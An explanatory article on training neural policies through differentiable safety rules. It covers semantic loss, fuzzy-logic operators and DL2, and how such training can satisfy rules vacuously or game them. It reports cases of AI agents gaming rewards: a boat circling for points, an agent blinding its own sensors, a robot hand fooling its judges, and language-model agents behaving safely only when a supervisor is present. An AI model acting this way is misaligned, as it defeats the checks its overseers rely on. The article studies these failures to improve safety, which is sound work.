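# Training a policy against a differentiable safety specification, and the risk that it games the specification

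## What does it mean to train a policy through a safety specification?

A safety specification is a set of written rules that define what counts as safe for a machine, such as "if there is an obstacle ahead, do not accelerate". Engineers have long used such rules to check finished systems. Since the 2010s, researchers have also translated them into differentiable functions, so that a neural network can learn from the rules by the same procedure it uses to learn from examples. This work is part of neurosymbolic AI, the field that combines neural networks with logic. Written rules leave things out, and evaluating them relies on probabilities and sensors that can be wrong. A network trained to score well on the rules may therefore raise its score by exploiting these omissions and errors, without becoming safer.

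### Policies, losses and gradients

A policy is the function that gives the probability of each action in each state. It is usually a neural network, a chain of simple calculations that depend on adjustable numbers called weights. For example, a car that can accelerate or brake might have a network with one input, a sensor reading of 2, and one weight, 0.5. The network multiplies the two to get a score z = 1, then uses the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) to turn the score into the probability of accelerating, which is 0.73.

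Suppose the right action was to brake. A loss is a number that grows as the output gets worse. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right action, which here is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Backpropagation finds it by working backwards from the loss and multiplying the slopes of the steps along the way. A small increase in z raises the loss by 0.73 times as much, and a small increase in the weight raises z by twice as much, so the slope for the weight is 1.46. Training moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A step of one tenth of the slope takes the weight from 0.5 to about 0.35, the probability of accelerating falls to 0.67, and the loss falls to 1.11. The same procedure trains large networks, which have millions of weights or more.

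Nobody can label the right action for every situation a car might meet. Reinforcement learning doesn't need these labels. The system, called the agent, acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more probable. But the agent learns by trial and error, so a car trained this way will sometimes crash during training.

### A rule inside the chain

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that can do nothing, accelerate, brake, or turn left or right. Its policy accelerates with probability 0.5. A second network, for perception, assigns probability 0.8 to an obstacle in front. One rule is that accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Under this rule alone, ignoring obstacles to the sides, the probability of a crash is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 =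 0.36, and the probability of being safe is 0.64.

That 0.64 is the policy's modelled safety, the number computed by the safety model. The safety model consists of the rules and the probabilities and sensors needed to evaluate them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) explicitly defines the number as a probability of safety "according to the encoded specification".

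To train on the number, Yang and colleagues used its negative logarithm as a loss, a case of what the literature calls semantic loss. Here the loss is −ln 0.64, or 0.45. Every step that produced the 0.64 was a multiplication or a subtraction, so gradients can be backpropagated through all of them. The slope of the loss with respect to the probability of accelerating is 0.8 × 0.9 / 0.64, about 1.13. The slope with respect to the probability of an obstacle is 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.64, about 0.70. Because both slopes are positive, training can lower the loss by making the car accelerate less, which is the intended effect, or by making the perception network less likely to report an obstacle. Gradients can reach both networks in this design, but in their experiments Yang and colleagues trained the sensors beforehand and then froze them, so only the policy could change.

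The logic itself does not have to be differentiable. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) lists the belief that it must be among the field's misconceptions. Training needs a gradient with respect to the network's weights, and several methods compute or estimate one while treating the logical solver as a black box.

One reason to train a policy through a safety specification is that networks frequently fail to learn critical safety properties from data, a finding that *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) takes as its starting point. Few designers want to collect examples of every kind of crash, and a rule supplies that knowledge directly. People can also read a rule and dispute it, which they can't do with a million weights. In *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues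 (2026) note the usual drawback, which is that somebody has to write the rule by hand.

Rules also give feedback on actions the agent never tries. Ordinary reinforcement learning learns from the action the car took. The safety model of Yang and colleagues scores the safety of every available action in the current state, so the policy can learn to avoid accelerating toward a wall without ever doing it. But if the rule is wrong about an action the car never takes, training experience won't reveal the error.

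### Loss, layer or check

The car example used the specification as a loss. Usually, as in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026), training minimizes a combination of a loss for breaking the rules and an ordinary loss for wrong predictions. The combined loss can therefore fall even if the network breaks the rules a little more, as long as its predictions improve enough. Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz (2022) surveyed the field in *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* and concluded that methods of this kind cannot guarantee that the network obeys the rules. *Vehicle* (2024), which presents a language for compiling written properties into losses, likewise states that the trained network may still violate those properties.

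A specification can also act as a layer that changes the policy's proposed action before the car moves. A traditional shield rejects any action that breaks a rule, while a probabilistic logic shield makes actions less likely in proportion to their modelled danger and lets gradients through. Marra and colleagues say that a loss encourages compliance while a layer enforces it, and that a shield's guarantees depend on assumptions about perception and the environment. A layer that blocks acceleration whenever the obstacle probability is high does nothing about an obstacle that the camera misses.

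The oldest use of a safety specification is to check a network after training. A verification program tries to prove that the finished network obeys the specification, or to find an input on which it does not. No gradient flows from the check, so the weights cannot adapt to its weaknesses. This protection is weaker when the same specification was also used in training, as in *Quantitative Linear Logic*, which uses one formula for both. Passing the check then confirms that the network obeys the formula, but the check misses anything the formula leaves out.

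### Specification gaming

The best-known example of a machine exploiting such a gap involves a video game score rather than a logical specification. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the score of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but does not directly reward progress around it. The researchers had assumed that an agent with a high score would race well. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players, even though it caught fire, crashed into other boats, and went the wrong way.

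In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) defined the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", a definition that most later work follows. They attributed the problem to how people specify the task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. A better algorithm can make the problem worse, since it may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss.

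For a policy that learns from a safety model, specification gaming needs a slightly tighter definition. A misspecification is any difference between the safety model and what its designers meant or what is true, such as a missing rule, a wrong probability or a faulty sensor. Specification gaming occurs when training exploits a misspecification to raise modelled safety or reward, while measured safety or the intended behaviour stays the same or gets worse. Measured safety is how often the system is actually safe, judged without relying on the safety model. Some authors use "specification gaming" more broadly. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), for instance, applies it to models that exploit flaws in a task after training has ended.

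A safety model can be wrong without the policy gaming it. In one environment that Yang and colleagues used, a car must stay off the grass. Its safety sensors detect grass in front and to either side but do not capture the car's inertia, so the model will misjudge some skids. This error would become gaming if manoeuvres that the model wrongly rates as safe earned a better score and training steered the policy towards them for that reason.

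Plain failure differs from gaming in that the policy does badly and its score shows it. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) saw this in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, where they trained language models to cross a small grid island to a goal. The smaller models misidentified water as the goal and learned to walk into it. The reward and the true performance were the same function in that task, so there was no difference to exploit, and the models' scores stayed poor.

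### Where a gap can be used

One place a policy can game the specification is in its choice of action. The rule "if there is an obstacle ahead, do not accelerate" doesn't cover coasting. In the simplified example above, the other four actions count as perfectly safe, so a car that is already moving fast can do nothing, hit the obstacle, and keep a modelled safety of 1. Training on the rule moves probability away from accelerating, and some of it may go to doing nothing. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) includes a small version of the boat race with a similar gap. The agent gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction, and it can earn as much by stepping back and forth on one tile as by sailing round the track.

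A policy also influences which states it visits. Suppose the car's camera misses obstacles in fog. Modelled safety will be high on foggy roads, and a car that learns to prefer them will raise its average modelled safety without driving any better. The CoastRunners exploit similarly depended on going to the lagoon and staying there. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of such anecdotes, that one has to examine the whole environment along with the reward. On a track without a lagoon, the agent would probably not have learned to circle. The safety loss of Yang and colleagues adjusts the probabilities of actions within each state the agent reaches. It gives no direct credit for heading towards states where the model overestimates safety, so pressure to do that would have to come from the reward.

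The remaining place is the perception that feeds the rule. An agent can act on the world so that its sensors receive misleading input. Leike and colleagues made a garden in which the agent earns reward for every tomato plant that looks watered, and put a bucket in it. With the bucket over its head, the agent perceives every plant as watered, and the plants dry out. Dharna and colleagues describe an unplanned case in which a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that the people judging it thought it had grasped the object. Training can also alter the perception network, as the slope of 0.70 in the car example would do if the sensors were not frozen. The network then learns to output "no obstacle", and the agent doesn't need to mislead its sensors.

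### Comparing modelled with measured safety

One test is to track modelled and measured safety side by side during training. Leike and colleagues built their environments for this kind of comparison. Each environment gives the agent a reward and has a performance function that the agent never observes. In the boat race, this hidden function counts net clockwise progress around the track.

Çağatan and Zhao reran that race with language models as the agents. Before training, the models did poorly on both the observed reward and the hidden score. After reinforcement learning, models with 7 and 14 billion weights reached an observed reward of about +22 by rocking back and forth on one tile, while their hidden score ended near 0, out of a possible +50 or so. Because this gap appeared during training, it suggests gaming rather than plain error, which would be the likelier explanation if the gap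 had been there from the start. The experiment used a reward and not a differentiable logical rule, so it shows that comparing the two scores can expose gaming but leaves open whether policies game safety specifications too.

The comparison is also only as good as the independent measure. Another environment has a tile that agents should always avoid, but stepping on it costs 30 points of observed reward only when a supervisor is present, which happens in half of the episodes. The hidden score deducts the 30 points every time. In runs that stopped before training had fully converged, the 14-billion-weight model reached an observed reward of about +40 and a hidden score of about +25. Both had risen a long way, but the difference of 15 is what we would expect if the agent avoided the tile when the supervisor was present and crossed it whenever the supervisor was away. The hidden score rose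 because it also rewards reaching the goal, and a count of unsupervised crossings would have looked much worse.

For policies that learn through a logical specification, Yang and colleagues counted actual violations in the environment and separately plotted modelled safety during training. They wanted to compare their method with other shields and did not set out to look for gaming.

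## How is a logical rule turned into a loss?

The car's loss came from a single rule that anybody can evaluate by hand. A realistic safety specification has many rules that share conditions, so it needs a general method that turns any formula and a network's outputs into a number with a gradient. Researchers have proposed several such methods, which mostly agree on whether a rule holds when every output is exactly true or exactly false. During training, though, a network's outputs lie between true and false, where the methods return different numbers and their gradients can point in different directions.

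### Semantic loss

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, defined semantic loss for rules built from statements that are either true or false. The network gives each statement i a probability pᵢ. An assignment settles every statement as true or false. To compute the loss, take each assignment that satisfies the rule and multiply the probabilities of its choices, using pᵢ where a statement is true and 1 − pᵢ where it is false. Then add up the products and take the negative logarithm:

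loss = −ln Σ (satisfying assignments) [ Π (true statements) pᵢ × Π (false statements) (1 − pᵢ) ]

The sum is the probability that the rule comes out true if one draws each statement independently.

The rule "exactly one of three outputs is true" can be turned into a loss by treating a network's outputs as independent probabilities. If the outputs are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the probability that only the first is true is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504. The probabilities for only the second and only the third are 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.054 and 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.024. The rule therefore holds with probability 0.582, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of that, 0.54. The loss is above zero even though the outputs add up to 1, because independent draws could make more than one output true, or none.

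A small increase in the first output raises the sum by 0.46 times as much, while an increase in either of the others lowers it by nearly 0.4 times as much. Training on the rule therefore makes the leading output more certain, whether or not it is correct. Outputs of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) both have a loss of zero.

This indifference can be useful when few examples have labels. Xu and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with labels for only 100 images. Adding the exactly-one rule as a loss on the unlabelled images raised test accuracy from 78.5 to 98.4 percent. The rule contains no information about what a 3 looks like, but it made the network commit to an answer on each unlabelled image, and training on the labelled images had already made most of those answers right. When all the images had labels, the rule made almost no difference. Xu and colleagues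 don't expect the same benefit without a strong underlying classifier.

The formula follows from a list of axioms. A rule that is always true has zero loss. A stricter rule never has a lower loss than a looser one that it implies. The losses of rules about separate sets of statements add up, and the loss for a single statement is −ln p, as it would be for a label. Outputs that exactly match a complete assignment have zero loss against it. Renaming the statements, or swapping true and false throughout, doesn't change the loss. Finally, if rules α and β cannot both hold, then for some constant K, K^(−loss) for "α or β" is the sum of K^(−loss) for α and K^(−loss) for β.

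Xu and colleagues proved that semantic loss is the only function that satisfies all of these axioms, up to a constant factor. Roughly, the axioms force K^(−loss) to obey the standard laws of probability, so the loss must be the logarithm of a probability. The last axiom nearly assumes this, and the axiom about separate statements assumes that the draws are independent. A reader who doubts either axiom has no reason to accept that semantic loss is the only such function.

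As a result, two logically equivalent ways of writing a rule always have the same loss. The translation is faithful to the rule, so the loss also omits whatever the rule leaves out.

A faithful loss takes more computation, because n statements have 2ⁿ assignments. In one of the experiments, a network has to pick the edges that form a path through a 4-by-4 grid, which has 24 edges and almost 17 million possible sets of them. Xu and colleagues avoid listing these by compiling the rule into a circuit of "and" and "or" gates. The inputs to each "and" gate share no statements, and the inputs to each "or" gate are never true together, so one can multiply probabilities at the "and" gates and add them at the "or" gates. In the resulting arithmetic circuit, one pass up computes the probability that the rule holds and one pass down computes every gradient, in time proportional to the circuit's size.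 For the exactly-one rule, this reduces the work from the order of n² to the order of n. Compilation happens once, before training. It is efficient for rules whose statements are loosely connected, but exact compilation is hard for some others.

In the grid experiment, the rule captures only part of the goal. It requires a valid path between two given points, while the right answer is the shortest path. Without semantic loss, 7.0 percent of the network's test answers were valid and 5.6 percent were right. With it, 69.9 percent were valid and 28.5 percent were right. Correct answers became five times as common, so this was not specification gaming. But the share of valid paths that were right fell from about 80 percent to 41 percent. The 80 percent is based on only about 20 valid paths, so the size of the drop is uncertain. In a second task, predicting how people rank types of sushi, valid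 rankings rose from 2.7 to 55.3 percent and right ones from 1.0 to 13.6 percent.

### Degrees of truth

Differentiable fuzzy logic avoids the sum over assignments. It gives each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and computes the truth of a compound statement directly from the truth of its parts. The cost grows only with the length of the formula. Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, compared the versions that researchers use. In their comparison "not a" is always 1 − a, but "and" and "or" vary:

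| Logic | a and b | a or b |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) |
| Product | ab | a + b − ab |

All of these give the usual answers when a and b are 0 or 1, but their gradients differ. Gödel's "and" sends the whole gradient to the smaller input. Łukasiewicz's "and" is flat whenever a + b is below 1, so a badly broken rule can produce no gradient at all. With the product, the gradient with respect to a is b. If both inputs are near zero, both get a weak gradient, even though the rule is then almost completely false. Taking the logarithm of the product removes this problem, since the gradient with respect to a becomes 1/a.

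Fuzzy logic can also give equivalent formulas different losses. Suppose the three outputs in the earlier example are each one third. Łukasiewicz's operators give the exactly-one rule a truth of 1 when it is written as "at least one is true, and no two are true together", but a truth of 0 when it is written as a list of the three allowed cases. Semantic loss uses a probability of 4/9 for both. When Xu and colleagues tried two fuzzy encodings of the rule on MNIST, one had a constant value and the other stayed within 0.01 of 1, so neither gave a useful training signal.

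The first formulation is more worrying for safety because a completely undecided network would get a perfect score. Nothing is missing from the rule itself, so the misspecification is in how the rule was translated into a loss.

### The gradient of "if P then Q"

Safety rules are usually conditional, so the translation of "if, then" matters most. One approach is to treat "if P then Q" as "not P, or Q" and apply one of the versions of "or" above. Another is to set the truth of the rule to the largest number b for which "P and b" is no truer than Q. These approaches give five common versions of "if, then". The table shows the truth of the rule under each version when P has truth p = 0.5 and Q has truth q = 0.1, and how fast it rises as p falls or q rises.

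| Version | Formula | Truth | Push to lower P | Push to raise Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kleene-Dienes | max(1 − p, q) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Gödel | 1 if p ≤ q, otherwise q | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Łukasiewicz | min(1 − p + q, 1) | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Reichenbach | 1 − p + pq | 0.55 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Goguen | 1 if p ≤ q, otherwise q/p | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 |

The Reichenbach version comes from product logic, and semantic loss leads to the same expression. The rule holds when P and Q are both false, when only Q is true, or when both are true, and the probabilities of these cases add up to (1 − p)(1 − q) + (1 − p)q + pq = 1 − p + pq. (Product logic and semantic loss part ways when a statement occurs twice. For "P or not P" with p = 0.5, product logic gives 0.75 and semantic loss uses a probability of 1.)

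The slope of 1 − p + pq is −(1 − q) with respect to p and p with respect to q, so the push to lower P is proportional to 1 − q and the push to raise Q is proportional to p. The push to lower P is stronger whenever p + q is below 1. Using the negative logarithm as the loss divides the sizes of both slopes by 0.55 in this example, giving 1.64 and 0.91, and leaves their ratio at 1.8.

Now let P be "there is an obstacle ahead" and Q be "the car does not accelerate". With p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, the car may well be facing an obstacle and will almost certainly accelerate, so the rule is needed. But the loss pushes almost twice as hard towards not reporting an obstacle as towards not accelerating.

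The imbalance also grows during training. If p and q follow their slopes in small steps, the quantity p² − (1 − q)² stays constant. If p starts at 0.5 and q at 0.1, p reaches 0 when q has risen only to 0.25. The rule is then perfectly true, even though the car still accelerates three times out of four. This is vacuous satisfaction, where the rule holds only because its condition is false.

In a network, the pushes are even more uneven because the gradient also passes through the function that turns each score into a probability. The slope of that function is p(1 − p) for P and q(1 − q) for Q, so the pushes on the two scores are 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 for P and 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045 for Q, a ratio of five to one. By the time P has fallen to 0.05, Q has only reached 0.15, and the truth value of the rule is 0.96. The larger push still switches from P to Q when p + q rises above 1.

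These calculations assume that P and Q have separate weights and that the rule is the only loss. In practice, training on labelled obstacles would counteract the fall in P, and freezing the perception network, as Yang and colleagues do, would prevent it. Rewriting the rule as the logically equivalent "If the car accelerates, there is no obstacle" doesn't help, because it produces the same two gradients.

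### Ravens and digits

Lowering P isn't always a mistake. Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen examined this in a companion paper, *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (2020), using the rule "all ravens are black". Suppose a network reports a raven that isn't black. The bird may really be black, the object may not be a raven, the network may be wrong on both counts, or it may have found a genuine exception. The world contains far more non-black things that aren't ravens than it contains ravens, so the most likely correction is that the object is not a raven, and lowering P is right on average.

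The score doesn't depend on how the rule is satisfied. One network might report a thousand black ravens and one non-black raven, while another reports a thousand non-black objects that aren't ravens and one non-black raven. "All ravens are black" is equally true for both, although the second network reported only one raven.

Van Krieken and colleagues tested the versions of "if, then" on MNIST, with labels for 1 percent of the images. The network had to recognise digits and judge whether two images showed the same digit. The rules connected these tasks, for example "if x is a zero and y is a zero, then x and y are the same digit". The researchers held back the remaining labels to check whether each push from the rules was in the right direction. Without any rules, the network was 95.0 percent accurate.

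| Version | Accuracy (%) | Share of the push that raises Q (%) | Pushes on Q that were right (%) | Pushes on P that were right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kleene-Dienes | 96.1 | 10 | 88 | 97 |
| Łukasiewicz | 97.0 | 50 | 3 | 97 |
| Reichenbach | 96.9 | 8 | 85 | 99 |
| Gödel | 90.6 | 100 | 7 | none |
| Goguen | 94.0 | 86 | 1 | 97 |

With Reichenbach's version, 92 percent of the push went towards lowering P, yet the network was almost 2 points more accurate than the one trained without rules. The Gödel version never lowers P, and it did worst, so simply deleting the push on P would be a poor remedy for the imbalance, at least in this task.

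The 99 percent is less impressive than it looks, because two random digits are both zeros only about once in a hundred pairs. Lowering "x is a zero and y is a zero" is therefore right about 99 percent of the time by default. Van Krieken and colleagues treat 99 percent as the level a version must exceed before one can be confident that it beats chance. The same could happen with an obstacle rule. If the road is clear 99 percent of the time, lowering "obstacle" everywhere is right 99 percent of the time but wrong whenever there is an obstacle, which is the case the rule was written for. Such a failure would barely lower overall accuracy, which is what the digit experiments measured.

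Van Krieken and colleagues proposed sigmoidal implications to reduce the imbalance. These pass the truth I of an ordinary implication through an S-shaped curve:

σ_I = [(1 + e^(s/2)) × σ(s(I − ½)) − 1] / (e^(s/2) − 1), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The constant s sets the curve's steepness, and the scaling keeps 0 at 0 and 1 at 1. The curve is meant to weaken the push from examples that already satisfy the rule. When p and q are both 0, the Reichenbach version has a truth value of 1 but still pushes P down with a slope of 1. With s = 9, the curve reduces that slope to about 0.1 and more than doubles the slopes of examples whose truth is near one half. More of the total push then comes from those examples, and the share that raises Q increases. But the curve multiplies both slopes of a given example by the same factor, so at p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, the push to lower P is still 1.8 times the push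 to raise Q.

The sigmoidal version of Reichenbach's implication reached 97.3 percent accuracy in the companion paper, against 96.9 for the original. In van Krieken and colleagues' longer study, the two tied at 96.3 percent under Adam, a popular training algorithm, and the sigmoidal version was ahead only under plain gradient descent. The choice of "and" and "or" had a far larger effect in that study. Replacing the product operators with Łukasiewicz's, with everything else fixed, cut accuracy from 97.0 to 20.3 percent in a task with rules about pairs of digits that add up to nine. The rules were correct in both cases, and a network trained without them scored about 95 percent.

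### Rules about every case

Most safety rules implicitly apply to every state, as in "if there is an obstacle, do not accelerate." Differentiable logics treat such a rule as a long "and" with one term for each state, which magnifies the peculiarities of each logic's "and" operator. Gödel's version takes the minimum, so only the worst case gets any gradient, and that case could be an exception to the rule. With Łukasiewicz's version, the gradient for n cases is nonzero on only 1/n! of the possible inputs, or about one in 3.6 million for ten cases. The logarithm of the product works best in the experiments of van Krieken and colleagues. It equals the sum of the logarithms of the individual truth values, much like the ordinary loss for labelled examples.

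A car has far too many possible states to list, so training evaluates the rule on a sample of them. Van Krieken and colleagues note in both papers that sampling makes the logic unsound, because different samples can give the same formula different truth values. A rule that fails in one state in a thousand will hold in every state of 94 percent of random samples of 64 states. A high score therefore doesn't prove that the rule holds in the states left out. With a policy, the sample can miss states systematically, because the states the policy visits depend on its actions.

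### Distances in place of truth values

Some rules are about quantities, such as a speed limit, and converting them to degrees of truth discards how far a limit has been exceeded. *DL2* (Fischer, Balunovic and colleagues, 2019) translates such rules into losses based on distance. The comparison a ≤ b becomes max(a − b, 0), which is zero when the comparison holds and otherwise equals the size of the violation. "And" adds two losses, so the result is zero only if both parts hold. "Or" multiplies them, so the result is zero if either part holds. DL2 has no general "not", so it moves negation inward to the comparisons, where "not (a ≤ b)" becomes "a > b".

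In DL2, the rule "if the obstacle is closer than 10 metres, drive at no more than 5 metres per second" becomes "distance ≥ 10 or speed ≤ 5". At a distance of 8 and a speed of 9, the loss is (10 − 8) × (9 − 5) = 8. Slowing down reduces the loss by 2 for each metre per second, while increasing the distance reduces it by 4 for each metre. If a trainable network estimates the distance, training can also reduce the loss by raising the estimate, even if the obstacle is no farther away. The gradient on the estimate grows as the car goes further over the speed limit.

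The choice of units also affects the loss. A rule that requires both the distance and the speed limit would have a loss of 2 + 4 = 6 here. If distance were measured in centimetres instead of metres, the distance violation would be 200 and the loss 204, so training would focus almost entirely on distance.

For rules that must hold throughout a region, Fischer and colleagues searched around each training input for the worst violation and then reduced the loss there, according to *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023). This finds failures that random sampling would miss, but the search follows gradients, so it can stop at a violation that isn't the worst.

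### What a partly satisfied rule means

Fischer and colleagues' loss is zero exactly when the network satisfies the rule. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) points out that this doesn't explain why reducing the loss from, say, 8 to 3 should bring the network any closer to satisfying it, though experiments show that it usually does. Training rarely reaches zero on every rule, so nearly all the scores a designer sees are nonzero and lack this explanation. Semantic loss is easier to interpret because every value corresponds to a probability, although the accuracy of that probability depends on the network's outputs and the assumption of independence.

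Ślusarz and colleagues found a related problem at the other end of the scale, where a true formula can get less than a perfect score. They translated several of these logics into a common language and checked whether every formula with a perfect score is provable and whether every provable formula gets a perfect score. DL2 and Gödel's logic pass the first test, but Gödel's logic fails the second. In their translation, "5 ≤ 3" has a truth value of 0.75, so "not (5 ≤ 3)", which is true, gets only 0.25. A network could obey a rule like this and still be penalized.

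A designer would like "A and A" to score the same as "A", the grouping of a long "and" to make no difference, and an improvement in any one part to raise the score of the whole. The last property, called shadow-lifting, lets a network make gradual progress on several rules at once. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) recounts an earlier proof by Varnai and Dimarogonas that no logic can have all three properties. Gödel's minimum lacks shadow-lifting, while the product lacks the first property, so stating a rule with a truth of 0.5 twice lowers its score to 0.25. In a long specification with overlapping rules, accidental repetition would therefore give some hazards more weight than others.

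Affeldt and colleagues checked the properties of seven such logics in Rocq, a proof checker, and concluded that product logic and DL2 offer the most promising compromise. They also found errors in earlier pen-and-paper work, including their own. For example, the values of some fuzzy versions of comparisons such as a ≤ b had to stay between 0 and 1, and researchers assumed they did until the formal proof failed. A designer who used one of those versions could have written every safety rule correctly and still trained the policy on incorrect loss values.

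## Do networks learn the rule or satisfy it vacuously?

The gradient of "if P then Q" suggests that training may satisfy a rule by making its condition false. Whether real networks do this depends on what else they are learning, since training on labels may discourage it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, tested this on networks that read handwritten digits. With every existing method they tried, the networks satisfied the rule vacuously. Language models trained on similar rules have done better, although some of the tests could not have detected the problem.

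### The missing 6

Li and colleagues removed the labels from only the 6s in the MNIST training images. They replaced these labels with the rule that if an image turned upside down is a 9, the image is a 6. The network learns 9s from labelled examples, so it should classify an upside-down 6 as a 9. The rule should then train it to classify the upright image as a 6.

A network trained without the rule classified about 73 percent of the upside-down 6s as 9s. It never classified an upright 6 correctly, because it had been given no label for one.

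The researchers then trained networks on the rule with semantic loss, DL2, two versions of a penalty method called PD, and DeepProbLog, a system that computes a rule's probability from a logic program. The rule holds for a 6 if the network classifies the upright image as a 6, doesn't classify the upside-down image as a 9, or both. The table shows percentages averaged over five runs. All columns except accuracy cover only the 6s.

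| Training | Accuracy, all digits | Rule holds | Upside-down image not classified as 9 | Upright image classified as 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 89.4 | 27.4 | 27.4 | 0.0 |
| Semantic loss | 85.5 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 |
| DL2 | 89.3 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 0.0 |
| DeepProbLog | 88.0 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 0.0 |
| PD, version 1 | 89.2 | 44.2 | 44.2 | 0.0 |
| PD, version 2 | 89.3 | 63.1 | 63.1 | 0.0 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 98.8 | 98.9 | 49.7 | 97.7 |

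With the existing methods, all of the improvement came from the network no longer classifying upside-down 6s as 9s. Semantic loss cut the share classified this way from 73 percent to 3 percent. It erased the knowledge that the rule relied on and taught the network nothing about 6s.

The labels on real 9s did not prevent this. Since 6s and 9s each make up about a tenth of the test images, a network that misses every 6 can be at most about 90 percent accurate. The DL2 network reached 89.3 percent, so it must have classified at least roughly nine in ten real 9s correctly. It also ruled out a 9 for 91 percent of the upside-down 6s, which means it had learned to tell them apart from real 9s. In the same way, a car's perception network might keep reporting obstacles in labelled images but stop reporting those in unlabelled images, where only the rule applies.

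The missing labels also explain why the rule had so little effect on the 6s. No labelled image is a 6, so ordinary training drives the output for "6" towards zero on all of them. If the network gives an upside-down 6 a 0.73 probability of being a 9, and the upright image a 0.001 probability of being a 6, semantic loss pushes down the score for "9" about 270 times as hard as it pushes up the score for "6".

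Li and colleagues also tested the networks on USPS, which contains digits from American mail. The networks trained with semantic loss, DL2 and their own method all satisfied the rule for 98.8 percent of the 6s, so the satisfaction score alone gives no reason to prefer one. The network trained with their method recognised 75.2 percent of the 6s, and the other two recognised 0 percent.

### Weighing both parts of the rule

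According to Li and colleagues, the existing losses fail because they measure whether a rule holds but not how. Their remedy starts by rewriting the rule as "the upside-down image is not a 9, or the image is a 6". Each part gets a cost based on distance, as in DL2. If S₁ is the cost for "not a 9" and S₂ the cost for "is a 6", the cost of the whole rule is

cost = min over τ of [ τ × S₁ + (1 − τ) × S₂ ], with τ between 0 and 1

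The weight τ is called a dual variable. It starts at one half, and training adjusts it along with the network. (For an "and", the weights maximise the cost instead, so the part with the worst violation counts most.)

In DL2, where the two costs multiply, the push to reduce S₂ weakens as the network stops detecting 9s. Under the new cost, that push is 1 − τ, regardless of S₁. If S₁ has fallen to 0.1 while τ is still 0.5, the push towards recognising the 6 is 0.5, compared with 0.1 in DL2.

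Li and colleagues also let the rule's weight adapt during training. The main term of their rule loss is the squared cost divided by twice the average cost in the current batch, so the same violation counts about 50 times more when the average cost is 0.01 than when it is 0.5. The digit experiments compare only the full method with other methods, so they don't show how much each change contributed.

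With this package, the network recognised 97.7 percent of the 6s. Its overall accuracy was 98.8 percent, comparable to that of a network trained with every label. In three further tasks (reading handwritten formulas, predicting distances in a graph and classifying photographs), the method had the best accuracy and rule satisfaction.

The network still ruled out a 9 for 49.7 percent of the upside-down 6s, compared with 27.4 percent for the network without the rule. The percentages in the table imply that it followed the intended pattern, recognising a 9 upside down and a 6 upright, for about 49 percent of the 6s. For nearly all the rest, it recognised the 6 but not the upside-down 9, so its answer was right but the rule's condition was false.

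The cost function does not favour the intended pattern over the vacuous one. Li and colleagues prove that once the weights settle, the cost of an "or" equals the smaller of its two costs, so a network can still reach zero cost by ruling out every 9. The remedy changes the path training takes but leaves the vacuous solution with a perfect score, so whether the remedy works could depend on details of the training.

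### A rerun on more systems

Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, repeated the experiment with more systems and their own method, which encodes the rules as a matrix. They also reversed the experiment, so that the 9s have no labels and the rule is "if the image turned upside down is a 6, the image is a 9". NeurASP uses a logical solver, Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, and DeepStochLog uses probabilistic grammars. The figures are percentages averaged over ten runs.

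| System | Accuracy, 6s unlabelled | Upside-down 6s not classified as 9s | 6s recognised | 9s recognised, 9s unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 88.4 | 33.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Semantic loss | 76.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepProbLog | 87.2 | 93.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NeurASP | 87.6 | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 60.5 | 99.6 | 7.8 | 0.0 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 83.5 | 96.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
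| DeepStochLog | 97.0 | 35.0 | 97.7 | 96.2 |
| Matrix method | 96.7 | 77.7 | 92.3 | 65.6 |

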